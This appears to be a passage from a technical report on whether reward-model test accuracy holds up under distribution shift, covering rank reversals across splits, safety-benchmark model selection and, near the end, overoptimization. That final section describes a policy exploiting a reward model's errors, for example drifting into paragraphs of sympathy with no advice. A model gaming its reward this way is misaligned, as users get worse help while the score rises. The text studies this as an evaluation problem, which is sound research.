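As a baseline, the researchers trained small neural networks for each person on a random 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the other 20%. They also grouped participants by stability, measured by how consistently they answered repeated questions and how well models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. A network based on the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

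For the forward test, they trained a model on one of a person's sessions and tested it on all the later ones. Among the 153 unstable participants, error grew significantly with the number of questions since training for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4. The trend for models trained on session 2 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The increases were generally smaller for other participants.

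A regression in the paper's appendix implies that, for a model trained on session 1, the unstable group's error rose by roughly four points between the start of session 2 and the end of session 5. For a model trained on session 4, it rose by about as much during session 5 alone. An average session took 22 minutes, so fatigue seems a more likely cause of this second increase than a change in moral values.

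The grouping also makes the finding less surprising. The researchers classified people as unstable partly because the models from their different sessions disagreed, so a model from one session was bound to have relatively high error on that group's other sessions. The main evidence for a change over time is that this error kept growing.

The study also does not measure how much a random split would have overestimated accuracy on later answers, because the random baseline had more training data than the forward models. For someone who completed all five sessions, the baseline trained on about 240 answers and the forward models on 60. For a direct comparison, one could train a model on 48 answers from one session, then test it on that session's other 12 answers and on the next session.

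### Changed values or noise

Each of the six repeated questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. A model that always predicted a person's usual answer would therefore be right about 80% to 94% of the time. To do better, a model would have to predict when the person would deviate.

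Repeating a question within a session measures momentary noise, while repeating it in a later session also picks up any change between sessions. Suppose a person has a settled preference but gives the other answer 10% of the time at random. Two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), whether they are minutes or days apart. If answers differ 18% of the time within a session and 30% of the time between sessions, something changed from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues pool both kinds of repeat in their stability score, so it can't separate momentary noise from change.

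The order of the answers is also informative. Someone who chooses patient A in every repeat of the first two sessions and patient B in every repeat after that has probably changed their mind. Someone who alternates probably found the choice close or paid little attention. With only two repeats per session, it is clear which explanation applies for some people but uncertain for many.

Even if a change lasts, a model may not be right to follow it. Participants with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out through practice what mattered to them. If they were tired, their early answers are the better guide to what they value, but if practice helped them, their late answers are. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers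 recommend also asking people for their reasons.

A developer therefore has to decide what counts as the correct label before making a forward split. If the aim is to predict what people will choose next month, next month's choices are correct even if they are hasty. If the aim is to represent a considered judgment, the majority of several answers from the same person is a better target. Random noise at a constant rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount at every date, so it can't by itself produce a steady decline, but noise that increases as raters become less careful could.

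In the study, members of the public made hypothetical decisions over about eight days, and nobody judged AI responses. The study shows that answers can change enough within days to affect a model's accuracy, but it doesn't show how quickly preferences between AI responses change over the months a reward model might be in use.

### Click prediction as a comparison

Models that predict ad clicks are also classifiers trained on people's choices, and their data include exact times. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used 40.4 million ad views from ten days in October 2014. He trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days and tested them on each of the next four. He then repeated this with all the dates shifted one day later, and also trained the same models on a random split of all ten days. The table shows the expected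 calibration error in one set of training runs.

| Model | Random split | Next day, first start date | Next day, second start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0051 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 |
| DeepFM | 0.0038 | 0.0069 | 0.0040 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 | 0.0044 |

At the first start date, the random split made all three models look better calibrated than they were on the following day. At the second, this was true only of logistic regression. DeepFM showed almost no difference, and DCN-v2 showed the opposite result. Retraining the neural networks with other random seeds changed their ratios considerably, so only the result for logistic regression is dependable. At the first start date, but not the second, the random split also overstated how well the models ranked views by their chance of a click. Part of the overstatement may have come from the random split's larger training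 set, which had 20% more data than the first forward split and 1% more than the second.

Calibration error did not grow steadily with time. For logistic regression, averaged over three training runs, it was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 on the four days after the first training period. On the two full days that Liu could test from both start dates, 28 and 29 October, the logistic regression trained on more recent data was worse calibrated, by 20% and 27%. A developer who used only one start date could easily have mistaken the quirks of a few days for a general trend.

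Liu also tried correcting the probabilities with recent data, but standard corrections fitted to the six hours before each test period increased the error in about a third of cases. For test days after the first, using the previous 12 hours instead reduced the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5. A small sample spread over those 12 hours worked nearly as well as all the data. If preference labels behave similarly, a few hundred fresh labels spread over several days and raters would be better for recalibration than the same number from one afternoon.

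These figures support testing from several start dates and with several training runs. They don't predict the loss for preference data, because advertisements and audiences change from day to day in ways that a reward model's raters may not.

### Simulated changes in preference

Because long-running preference data are scarce, researchers also simulate changes in preferences. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses one reward model to label earlier comparisons and another to label later ones, with either a sudden or a gradual switch. Other experiments switch between the opinions of different groups of people.

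Son and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on time as well as on the prompt and response. To train a policy that suits preferences at the present time T, they multiply the loss for a comparison from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1 and one from ten steps earlier has a weight of 0.35. They apply the weights to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same weighting works for a reward model. They report that when preferences changed, their method did much better than methods that ignore time, and that it did about as well when preferences stayed the same.

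These experiments test whether a method can handle a change of known size and speed. They don't measure how fast people's preferences change, because the researchers chose the speed, and two reward models can differ in ways that one person's views at two dates would not. The right value of γ depends on how fast preferences actually change. With γ = 0.9, all the past data together count for no more than ten steps' worth of new data, which is wasteful if preferences are stable and the apparent changes are noise. A developer with dated human labels can choose γ by training with several values, including 1 (no discounting), and using a forward split to see which best predicts the later labels.

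## Whether random and deployment-shaped splits rank models differently

If every candidate reward model loses six points of accuracy in use, the one with the best holdout score is still the best choice. A developer who only has to pick one can then ignore the loss. The argument that a random holdout can lead to the wrong pick has four steps:

1. A random holdout measures accuracy on the source of the training data.
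2. The data in use differ from that source.
3. The difference costs some models more accuracy than others.
4. The order of the models in use can therefore differ from their order on the holdout.

Step 1 is true by construction, and step 2 is usually true. In RLHF, for example, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the policy's prompts and responses differ substantially from the benchmark's.

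But both steps would be just as true if every model lost the same six points. The conclusion depends on step 3, and on how unequal the losses are. Suppose model A leads model B by g points on the holdout, and they lose d(A) and d(B) points in use. B overtakes A only if

d(A) − d(B) > g

Moving from a random split to a deployment-shaped one changes the ranking only if some models' scores drop more than others', and a small difference in the drops is enough to swap two models that were nearly tied.

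In the example below, model A is better at judging chat responses and model B is better at judging code. Each model's overall accuracy is the average of its two accuracies, weighted by the share of each kind of prompt.

| | Chat | Code | 80% chat, 20% code | 30% chat, 70% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 55% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 74% | 65% | 72.2% | 67.7% |

If the training source is 80% chat, model A leads model B by 2.8 points on a random holdout. If the service that uses the model gets 30% chat, B leads by 5.2 points, because A's score drops by 12.5 points and B's by only 4.5. That 8-point difference is larger than A's original lead. B leads whenever the share of chat is below 62.5%.

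The holdout contained both kinds of prompt, so reweighting its results by category would have predicted this. If A had been better at both chat and code, no mixture of the two would have put B ahead. For a kind of prompt, response or rater that the holdout lacks, the developer needs a new test or some evidence about how much the losses tend to differ between models.

A deployment-shaped split may lower some reward models' accuracy more than others'. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly prefer responses from the language model they were built on. A new policy could therefore affect two reward models differently if it shares a base model with only one of them.

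### Explicit and implicit reward models

The clearest reversal on preference data comes from Razin and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting a score from a language model. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with an added output layer that produces the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is the language model before training on comparisons, π is the same model afterwards, and β is a positive constant. A response gets a high score if training made it more probable.

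The researchers built both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss, and trained each with three random seeds. They did this once with UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and once with RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table shows average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Its own test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
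| UltraFeedback | The same test set, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Its own test set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded UltraFeedback, and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

With UltraFeedback as the training data, the explicit models beat the implicit ones by 10.6 points on the holdout but trailed them by 9.9 points on mathematics and code. The standard deviations across seeds are at most 1.2 points, so random variation between training runs can't explain the reversal. Razin and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit models separately for each language model, counting accuracies within one point as a tie. Explicit models again did better under rewording, and implicit ones did as well or better in new domains.

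The implicit models scored higher on mathematics and code than on their own test set, presumably because those comparisons are easier. Both kinds of model were evaluated on the same tests, so the higher scores don't weaken the evidence for a reversal.

The results for RewardMATH show a different problem. The two kinds of model tied at close to 100% on the holdout, but the implicit models scored close to chance on mathematics problems from another source. A developer who looked only at the holdout would have thought the choice between them made no difference.

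Razin and colleagues explain the weakness under rewording by analyzing how a training step on one comparison changes the scores of other responses. For simplicity, they hold the internal representations fixed. In an explicit model, the step raises a new response's score if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Representations capture meaning, so if the new response paraphrases the preferred one, its score rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the two responses contain, so the step can lower the score of a paraphrase that shares few tokens with the preferred response.

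They tested this with prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer the ones that agree. On new prompts with the same responses, the explicit and implicit models were both right every time. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

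The explanation covers rewording but not the implicit models' advantage on mathematics and code, which the researchers leave to future work. They suggest that a random holdout is a mild test of rewording, since its responses resemble the training responses in content but use different words. If so, model rankings on a random holdout are a reasonable guide to rankings under new wording but a poor guide to rankings in a new domain.

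In an earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that implicit models fitted the training data about as well as explicit ones but generalized less well, with an average drop in accuracy of 3% across five out-of-distribution settings. They concluded that developers should keep using explicit models. But a model that does worse on average can still do better under one kind of shift, so this advice may be wrong for a developer who trains on general chat and will use the model to score code.

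A reversal is probably more likely than usual when comparing these two kinds of model, because they compute their scores differently. Most developers instead choose among explicit reward models that differ in their base model, data or training settings.

### How large a lead has to be

When models are close in accuracy, two tests will often rank them differently by chance. If two models are equally accurate on both tests and the results are independent, they will swap places about half the time. The developer has to check that each lead is larger than the noise before treating a swap as evidence about the splits.

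Both models judge the same comparisons, so the noise depends on how often they disagree. When they pick different responses, exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share q of n comparisons, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about

√(q / n)

With 1,000 comparisons and disagreement on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference between the two models' accuracies is √(0.2 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. Treating the accuracies as coming from separate test sets would give about 2.0 points, because that calculation ignores how often both models are right or both are wrong.

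A lead therefore has to be about 2.8 points to be two standard errors from zero. Model A's lead on the random holdout in the chat and code example is that size, so with 200 disagreements, A is right in 114 and B in 86. Two equally good models would produce a result at least that uneven about 5% of the time (by McNemar's test). B's lead of 5.2 points in the other mixture would be much less likely to arise by chance.

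Establishing a reversal requires both A's lead on one test and B's lead on the other to pass such a check. The claim that the two models lost different amounts of accuracy between the tests is weaker. If A leads by one point on the holdout and B leads by one point on the other test, the gap has changed by two points. With 1,000 separate comparisons in each test, the standard error of that change is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points, so the result is compatible with no change. A single test would need 8,000 comparisons, at the same rate of disagreement, for a one-point lead to reach two standard errors.

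These calculations assume independent comparisons. If several comparisons share a prompt, the developer should calculate the difference for each prompt and estimate uncertainty from the variation between prompts. With more candidates, more pairs can change order by chance. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six are equally good, seven or eight pairs will change order between two tests on average. A low rank correlation between the tests is then expected and is not evidence of distribution shift. A second random holdout of the same size is a good control because it shows how much the order changes when the source stays the same.

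### Training methods compared across datasets

Le and colleagues give the largest set of comparisons between results on a dataset's own test split and results on other preference data. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one at a time and testing on its test split and on the other two datasets in its category.

In each case, a small "weak" reward model learned from the original labels and then labelled more comparisons to train a larger "strong" one. The researchers compared four ways to train the strong model on these imperfect labels. The naive method uses the weak model's labels as they are. The confidence-based method adds a loss term that encourages confident predictions. In SEAM, the strong language model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model uses those reasons to choose the labels. ANCHOR, the researchers' own method,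 penalizes the strong model if its internal representations move far from where they started. For comparison, the researchers also trained a strong model on the original labels.

They measure each method by its gain over the weak model, first on the source dataset and then on another dataset. A third measure, the Net Transfer Score, is the gain on the other dataset minus any loss on the source. The table shows the accuracies of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset with human judgments of helpfulness.

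| Trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Naive | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Weak model | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |

SEAM ranked last by far on HelpSteer3, 17.4 points behind the naive method, and first on Anthropic Helpful, 8.5 points ahead of it. The test sets have 915 and 2,332 comparisons, so the standard errors of these differences are at most 3.3 and 2.1 points, even if the two models disagreed on every comparison. The reversal is therefore too large to be sampling noise. One possible reason for it is that labels based on general principles reflect less of what HelpSteer3's own raters preferred.

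SEAM's Net Transfer Score on Anthropic Helpful is −5.7, because its gain of nearly 10 points there doesn't make up for a loss of almost 16 on HelpSteer3. This measure is useful if the reward model will also score data like its training data. If it will only score data like Anthropic Helpful, the loss on HelpSteer3 doesn't matter and the measure ranks SEAM too low.

Other training sets gave almost the same order everywhere, as this second table for the Llama models shows.

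| Trained on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 77.8% | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| Strong model, original labels | 77.3% | 71.3% | 64.7% |
| Naive | 76.7% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| Confidence-based | 75.9% | 67.9% | 62.4% |
| Weak model | 74.9% | 64.5% | 62.1% |
| SEAM | 68.3% | 58.8% | 62.3% |

The study covers two families of language model and six training datasets, with two outside datasets for each training dataset, which makes 24 pairs of a source test and an outside test. For each pair, the accuracies that Le and colleagues report can be used to rank the six models on both tests. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings range from −0.60 to 0.94 and average 0.33, or 0.44 without SEAM. Many of the models score within a point of each other, so noise accounts for part of the disagreement.

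For a developer choosing a model, the accuracy lost by a wrong pick matters more than the correlation. By the same accuracies, the model that scored highest on the source test was also the best on the outside dataset in 6 of the 24 pairs. On average it was 2.0 points behind the best model there, and in the worst case 9.9 points behind. A random pick from the six models would have been 2.9 points behind on average, so choosing by the source test avoided only about a third of the loss. Both averages are slightly too high, because the best model's lead on the outside dataset is partly luck.

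The ranking of the methods was much more stable when averaged over datasets. The table shows how far each method fell short of Le and colleagues' point of comparison, a strong model trained on the original labels of the dataset used for the test.

| Method | Shortfall on the source dataset | Shortfall on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | −0.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Naive | 1.0 points | 6.4 points |
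| Confidence-based | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |
| SEAM | 8.7 points | 8.1 points |

Only the naive and confidence-based methods swapped places, and they were 0.1 points apart on the other datasets. Most of the shortfall on those datasets was also common to all four methods. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels fell short by 5.2 points, and the weak labels added 0.2 to 2.8 points to that shortfall, depending on the method. An average over many outside datasets could therefore suggest that the source test ranks methods well, but a developer with one particular target could still be badly misled.

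The source test also worked well for a narrower decision, choosing the strength of ANCHOR's penalty. Le and colleagues chose the strength from three values, using accuracy on HelpSteer3 with the Llama models. In the three training settings where they tried all three values, the chosen one was the best or tied for best on the source test and on both outside datasets.

Some of the smaller reversals fail the check for noise. In one, ANCHOR with the Qwen models, trained on HelpSteer3, showed the 0.33-point gain mentioned earlier on HelpSteer3 and a 2.61-point loss on Anthropic Helpful. If the strong model and its weak teacher disagree on 20% of comparisons, the standard errors are 1.5 and 0.9 points respectively, so the result was probably a tie on HelpSteer3 and a loss on Anthropic Helpful.

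Le and colleagues trained every model with three seeds and report standard deviations of at most 0.77 points. About 40% of these standard deviations are either 0.72 or 0.77, which would be surprising if the runs were independent. The sizes of the test sets are a safer basis for judging the differences.

The study can't show which kind of change changes the models' ranking because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Anthropic Helpful's prompts average 162 tokens and its preferred responses 56, compared with 565 and 389 in HelpSteer3. The datasets also have different raters and instructions, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. The researchers therefore describe the shift as compound.

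### Evidence from other systems

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and deployment-shaped splits with many more models. They studied neural networks that locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. They trained each of 112 configurations three times, once with a random split, once with a test set from a phone that was absent from training, and once with a test set from a new person carrying a new phone.

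The score is macro precision, which is the share of the model's predictions of each location that are correct, averaged over locations. The median fell from 0.992 on the random split to 0.797 for a new phone and 0.532 for a new person.

| Configurations compared | Random and new phone | Random and new person | New phone and new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 96, without the negative control | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.82 |

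The table shows Spearman correlations between the rankings. The negative control consists of 16 configurations that received only the strength of the field, without its direction. They failed on all three splits, which was enough to produce the weak positive correlations in the upper row. Without these configurations, the ranking on the random split was unrelated to the ranking on either of the other two splits. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on the other two.

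One cause of different rankings is an input that helps only on familiar data. In a second mine, adding the phone's tilt and heading to the type of input that transferred best raised precision by a median of 0.010 on the random split. It lowered precision by 0.202 for a new phone and by 0.174 for a new person, and it did not improve precision for a new person in any of the 144 matched pairs of configurations. The networks had probably learned how particular people carried particular phones. A reward model that learns one generator's formatting could fail in the same way.

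Leakage also contributed. The networks' inputs were overlapping windows of the signal, and two consecutive windows could share 99.86% of their readings. A random split therefore puts near-copies of the test windows into the training set, and partly ranks the configurations by how much they benefit from the overlap. A split that put each walk through the mine entirely in training or entirely in test might have agreed better with the tests on new phones and people. The new person's recordings also came from a new phone, so the new-phone and new-person tests are not independent, and their agreement of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks.

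Retraining can also change how models rank. Platte and colleagues retrained one configuration many times and found that its average score easily passed their test, but its worst 5% of runs did far worse than guessing. The paired calculation above treats the two trained models as fixed. That is enough for choosing between two finished reward models, but showing that one training method is better than another requires several runs of each.

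In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much more harmful output results from choosing a language model on the wrong data. They used published safety tests that record which requests led each model to produce harmful output. They picked the model with the lowest rate of harmful output on some of the requests. The selection cost is the difference between that model's rate on the remaining requests and the lowest rate any model had on them.

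For a pool of two models, the added harm is zero if they keep their order and equals the gap between them if they swap. The average therefore depends on how often they swap and how large the gap is when they do. A random split also leads to some added harm because of noise, so it is a useful control. The table shows the average added harm for pools of two, in percentage points.

| Safety test | Models | Random split | Whole categories held out | 95% interval for the difference |
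|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, HarmBench part | 44 | 0.26 | 4.54 | 3.29 to 4.91 |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| HELM, XSTest part | 44 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.13 to 0.35 |
| HELM, SimpleSafetyTests part | 44 | 0.74 | 0.64 | −0.41 to 0.47 |
| XSTest | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.27 to 0.08 |

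Three of the seven tests met Bhatti and Vaddina's preregistered criterion, an interval entirely above zero. They later added a check that shuffled the category labels while keeping the group sizes fixed, and four tests passed it clearly. In three of the four tests that missed the preregistered criterion, some models never produced harmful output, which leaves little room for a bad choice.

Only the first row shows a large effect, and much of it comes from one category. When the analysis covered every pair of models, removing the copyright requests cut the difference between the two splits from 4.1 to 1.1 points. The size of the effect also depends on who judges the harm. In that row, an output counts as harmful if either of two language-model judges labeled it harmful. When the developer chose between two models, the result held under each judge alone, with losses of 2.9 and 4.3 points when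 categories were held out and 0.2 on random splits. When the developer could choose from all 44 models, the loss was 11.3 points under the combined label and 1.2 under the GPT judge alone.

The effect did not appear on LLMRouterBench, a benchmark for systems that send each request to one of several language models. With its full pool of 20 models, the model picked on the training data performed as well as the best model in hindsight, whether the split was random or held out whole datasets. A preregistered shift test on the same benchmark also failed. This would happen if one model led by enough in every group, just as no mixture of chat and code could put model B ahead if model A were better at both.

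These studies show that unequal losses are sometimes, but not always, large enough to change how models rank, though none of the studies covers reward models or preference data. Holding out whole categories is also a severe test, and it resembles deployment only if users will send kinds of requests the developer has never seen.

### When accuracies rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that, across a wide range of computer vision models, accuracy on test data from the training source was often strongly correlated with accuracy on shifted data. The tests included new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. If it also held for reward models, a random holdout would put the candidates in roughly the right order, even though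 all of them would lose accuracy in use.

The finding is compatible with reversals among close candidates. Suppose that each model's accuracy in use is its holdout accuracy minus a constant, with individual deviations that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the candidates' holdout accuracies have a standard deviation of s, the correlation between the two accuracies is

s / √(s² + 1.5²)

The correlation is 0.98 for a collection that ranges from poor to excellent models (s = 8 points), but only 0.55 for a shortlist with s = 1 point. A plot of hundreds of models can therefore look like a straight line even though the random holdout gives little help in choosing among the best five. A developer can use the random holdout to discard the weak candidates, then compare the remaining few on a deployment-shaped test.

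Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations under some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) likewise reports a weak correlation on Camelyon17, but it also reports one on the wildlife photographs, where Miller and colleagues had found a strong one. The strength of the correlation can therefore depend on the details of the study, even on the same dataset.

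The same paper offers a warning sign that needs no labels from the new setting. It measures how often pairs of models give the same prediction, on familiar data and on shifted data. Across eight datasets, where the models' accuracies on the two kinds of data had a strong linear relation, their agreement rates did too. Where the relation between accuracies was weak, so was the relation between agreement rates. A developer with unlabelled responses from a new policy could compute these rates for reward models, although the evidence comes from other classifiers.

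The correlation is negative in some conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on satellite images and on handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the label. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on shifted data when many were wrong. On the satellite images, this reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

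Preference data usually meet only one of these conditions. The labels are noisy, because raters often disagree and many labels are close to arbitrary, but developers tend to train on the data for only one pass. A reward model trained for many passes on noisy labels would be more at risk of a negative correlation. No one has shown such a correlation for reward models, so this is an inference from image classifiers.

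The results from Razin and colleagues suggest another way the correlation could fail. Accuracy on the random and deployment-shaped splits might rise together within each of two groups, explicit and implicit reward models, but along a different line for each group. A random holdout would then rank models correctly within each group but wrongly between groups. Razin and colleagues compared the two groups, but with too few models in each to test this.

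A short search found no study that splits one preference dataset in several ways and ranks many reward models on each split. The nearest evidence from other kinds of data includes the sensor study and the two tabular datasets in *Beyond IID*, where random and group splits produced only moderately similar model rankings. The only comparisons for preference data are between datasets, where the prompts, responses and raters all differ at once.

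To test whether random and deployment-shaped splits rank models differently, researchers could hold out some prompts, generators, raters and recent dates from one dataset and train 20 or more reward models on the rest. They would then rank the models on each held-out part and on two separate random holdouts of the same size. If the rankings from the two random holdouts had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.85 with the ranking on new generators, a developer could safely use a random holdout to choose a reward model for a new policy. If the correlation with new generators were only 0.3, the developer would need a separate test to make that choice.

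Ranking only a few models gives weak evidence about whether two splits agree. Platte and colleagues also ranked eight types of input instead of all their configurations, and found no significant agreement between the random split and the others. With eight items, Kendall's tau has to reach 0.64 to be significant, and they calculate that a true value of 0.5 would produce a significant result only 35% of the time. Their four comparisons with the random split therefore rule out strong agreement but not moderate agreement. A comparison of four or six reward models can show even less about how well the ranking on one test predicts the ranking on another.

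## Whether test accuracy predicts results once a reward model is optimized against

A test set may match a policy's responses when training starts but no longer resemble them a few hundred steps later. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model causes part of the distribution shift. Shifts due to new users, raters or dates, by contrast, happen regardless of which reward model a developer chooses.

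### How training moves the policy away from the test set

Suppose raters preferred the warmer response to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and made similar choices on many other prompts. The responses they compared had between zero and two sentences of sympathy, and the reward model learned to add about a point for each one. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. Most have zero to two sentences of sympathy, and a few have three.
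2. The reward model gives the highest scores to the ones with three sentences.
3. The training algorithm makes responses like these more likely.
4. In the next round, three sentences are common and a few responses have four or five. No rater has compared responses like these, so their scores are extrapolations.

After enough rounds, the user gets a paragraph of sympathy and no advice. The average score rises throughout, but the responses improve at first and then get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. The reward model's accuracy on its holdout does not change, because the holdout still contains responses with zero to two sentences of sympathy.

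No fixed split can fully reproduce this shift, because the policy only produces the relevant responses during training, and which ones it produces depends on the reward model. For example, a different reward model that scored long lists too highly would push the same policy toward long lists.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training the reward model and the agent at the same time, with the user giving feedback throughout, so that the user can see the agent's new behaviour and correct the reward model. It also notes that machine learning models are known to perform poorly outside their training distribution. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes periodically collecting fresh human feedback as the standard, but slow and costly, remedy for overoptimization. A developer who instead trains against a fixed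 reward model has to predict the result from a fixed test.

Best-of-n selection is easier to test for, because the policy doesn't change and a developer can sample its responses in advance. But selection still favours responses that the reward model overrates, so the highest-scoring of 16 responses is more likely than the others to be scored too high.

### When accuracy alone would predict the outcome

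Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a simple case in which the score r is the true reward r* plus noise z:

r = r* + z

The noise is independent of the true reward, and both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ for the noise and σ* for the true reward. Among responses that score c points above average, the expected true reward is above average by

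c × σ*² / (σ*² + σ²)

If the noise in a reward model's scores varies as much as the true reward, only half of any gain in score is real. A response that scores 3 points above average then has a true reward 1.5 points above average.

These assumptions also connect accuracy to the result of best-of-n selection. A reward model with pairwise accuracy a achieves the following share of the improvement that selection by the true reward would bring:

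share kept = sin(π(a − ½))

The share is 0.59 at 70% accuracy, 0.81 at 80% and 0.95 at 90%, whatever n is. In this case a developer needs to know only the accuracy. The true reward also never falls as n grows, so a fall in a real experiment means the assumptions don't hold.

Test accuracy often won't predict results once a policy is optimized against the reward model, because the reward model's errors are rarely independent noise. In the sympathy example, the reward model makes the same error on every response with five sympathetic sentences, and the policy learns to produce those responses during training. Two reward models can have the same accuracy while one has scattered errors and the other has errors that a policy can exploit.

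### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Measuring how well accuracy predicts outcomes requires a true reward to compare against. Researchers have no formula for people's preferences, so Wen and colleagues used reward models as substitutes. They trained ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a mixture of public preference datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. They measured an imperfect model's accuracy by how often it agreed with the "true" one on comparisons from RewardBench.

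The researchers optimized the same Llama model against each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-n with n = 1,280, and the other was PPO without any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measured the result as

share kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy optimized against the true reward. If π* raises the average true reward from 2 to 5 and π raises it from 2 to 4.1, the share kept is 0.7. The paper calls this the normalised drop ratio, although a higher value means a smaller loss.

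The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share kept was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. To test picking the most accurate reward model, Wen and colleagues scored its policy 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with an expected 0.31 for a random pick from nine.

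They then varied the test set to see which features made accuracy a better predictor. Each row in the table below uses test responses from a different source.

| Source of the test responses | Correlation for best-of-n | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix of models | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B, the policy before optimization | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
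| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Testing on the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO, so matching the generator did not consistently help. The PPO advantage over the original mix is also too small to rely on. For PPO without a penalty, an appendix reports a correlation of 0.484 instead of 0.610, for what the paper describes as the same reward models. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is more than three times the PPO advantage.

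How well accuracy predicted results depended more on the quality of the responses than on which model wrote them. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted best when the preferred responses were of middling quality and the rejected ones were worse. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred responses were near the top of the quality range and the rejected ones were in the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to rank higher-quality responses correctly.

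Measuring accuracy on the same category of prompts as the outcome helped for best-of-n. The next table compares the result for that category with the average result for the other four.

| Category of the outcome | Best-of-n, same category | Best-of-n, other categories | PPO, same category | PPO, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Difficult chat | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
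| Code | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

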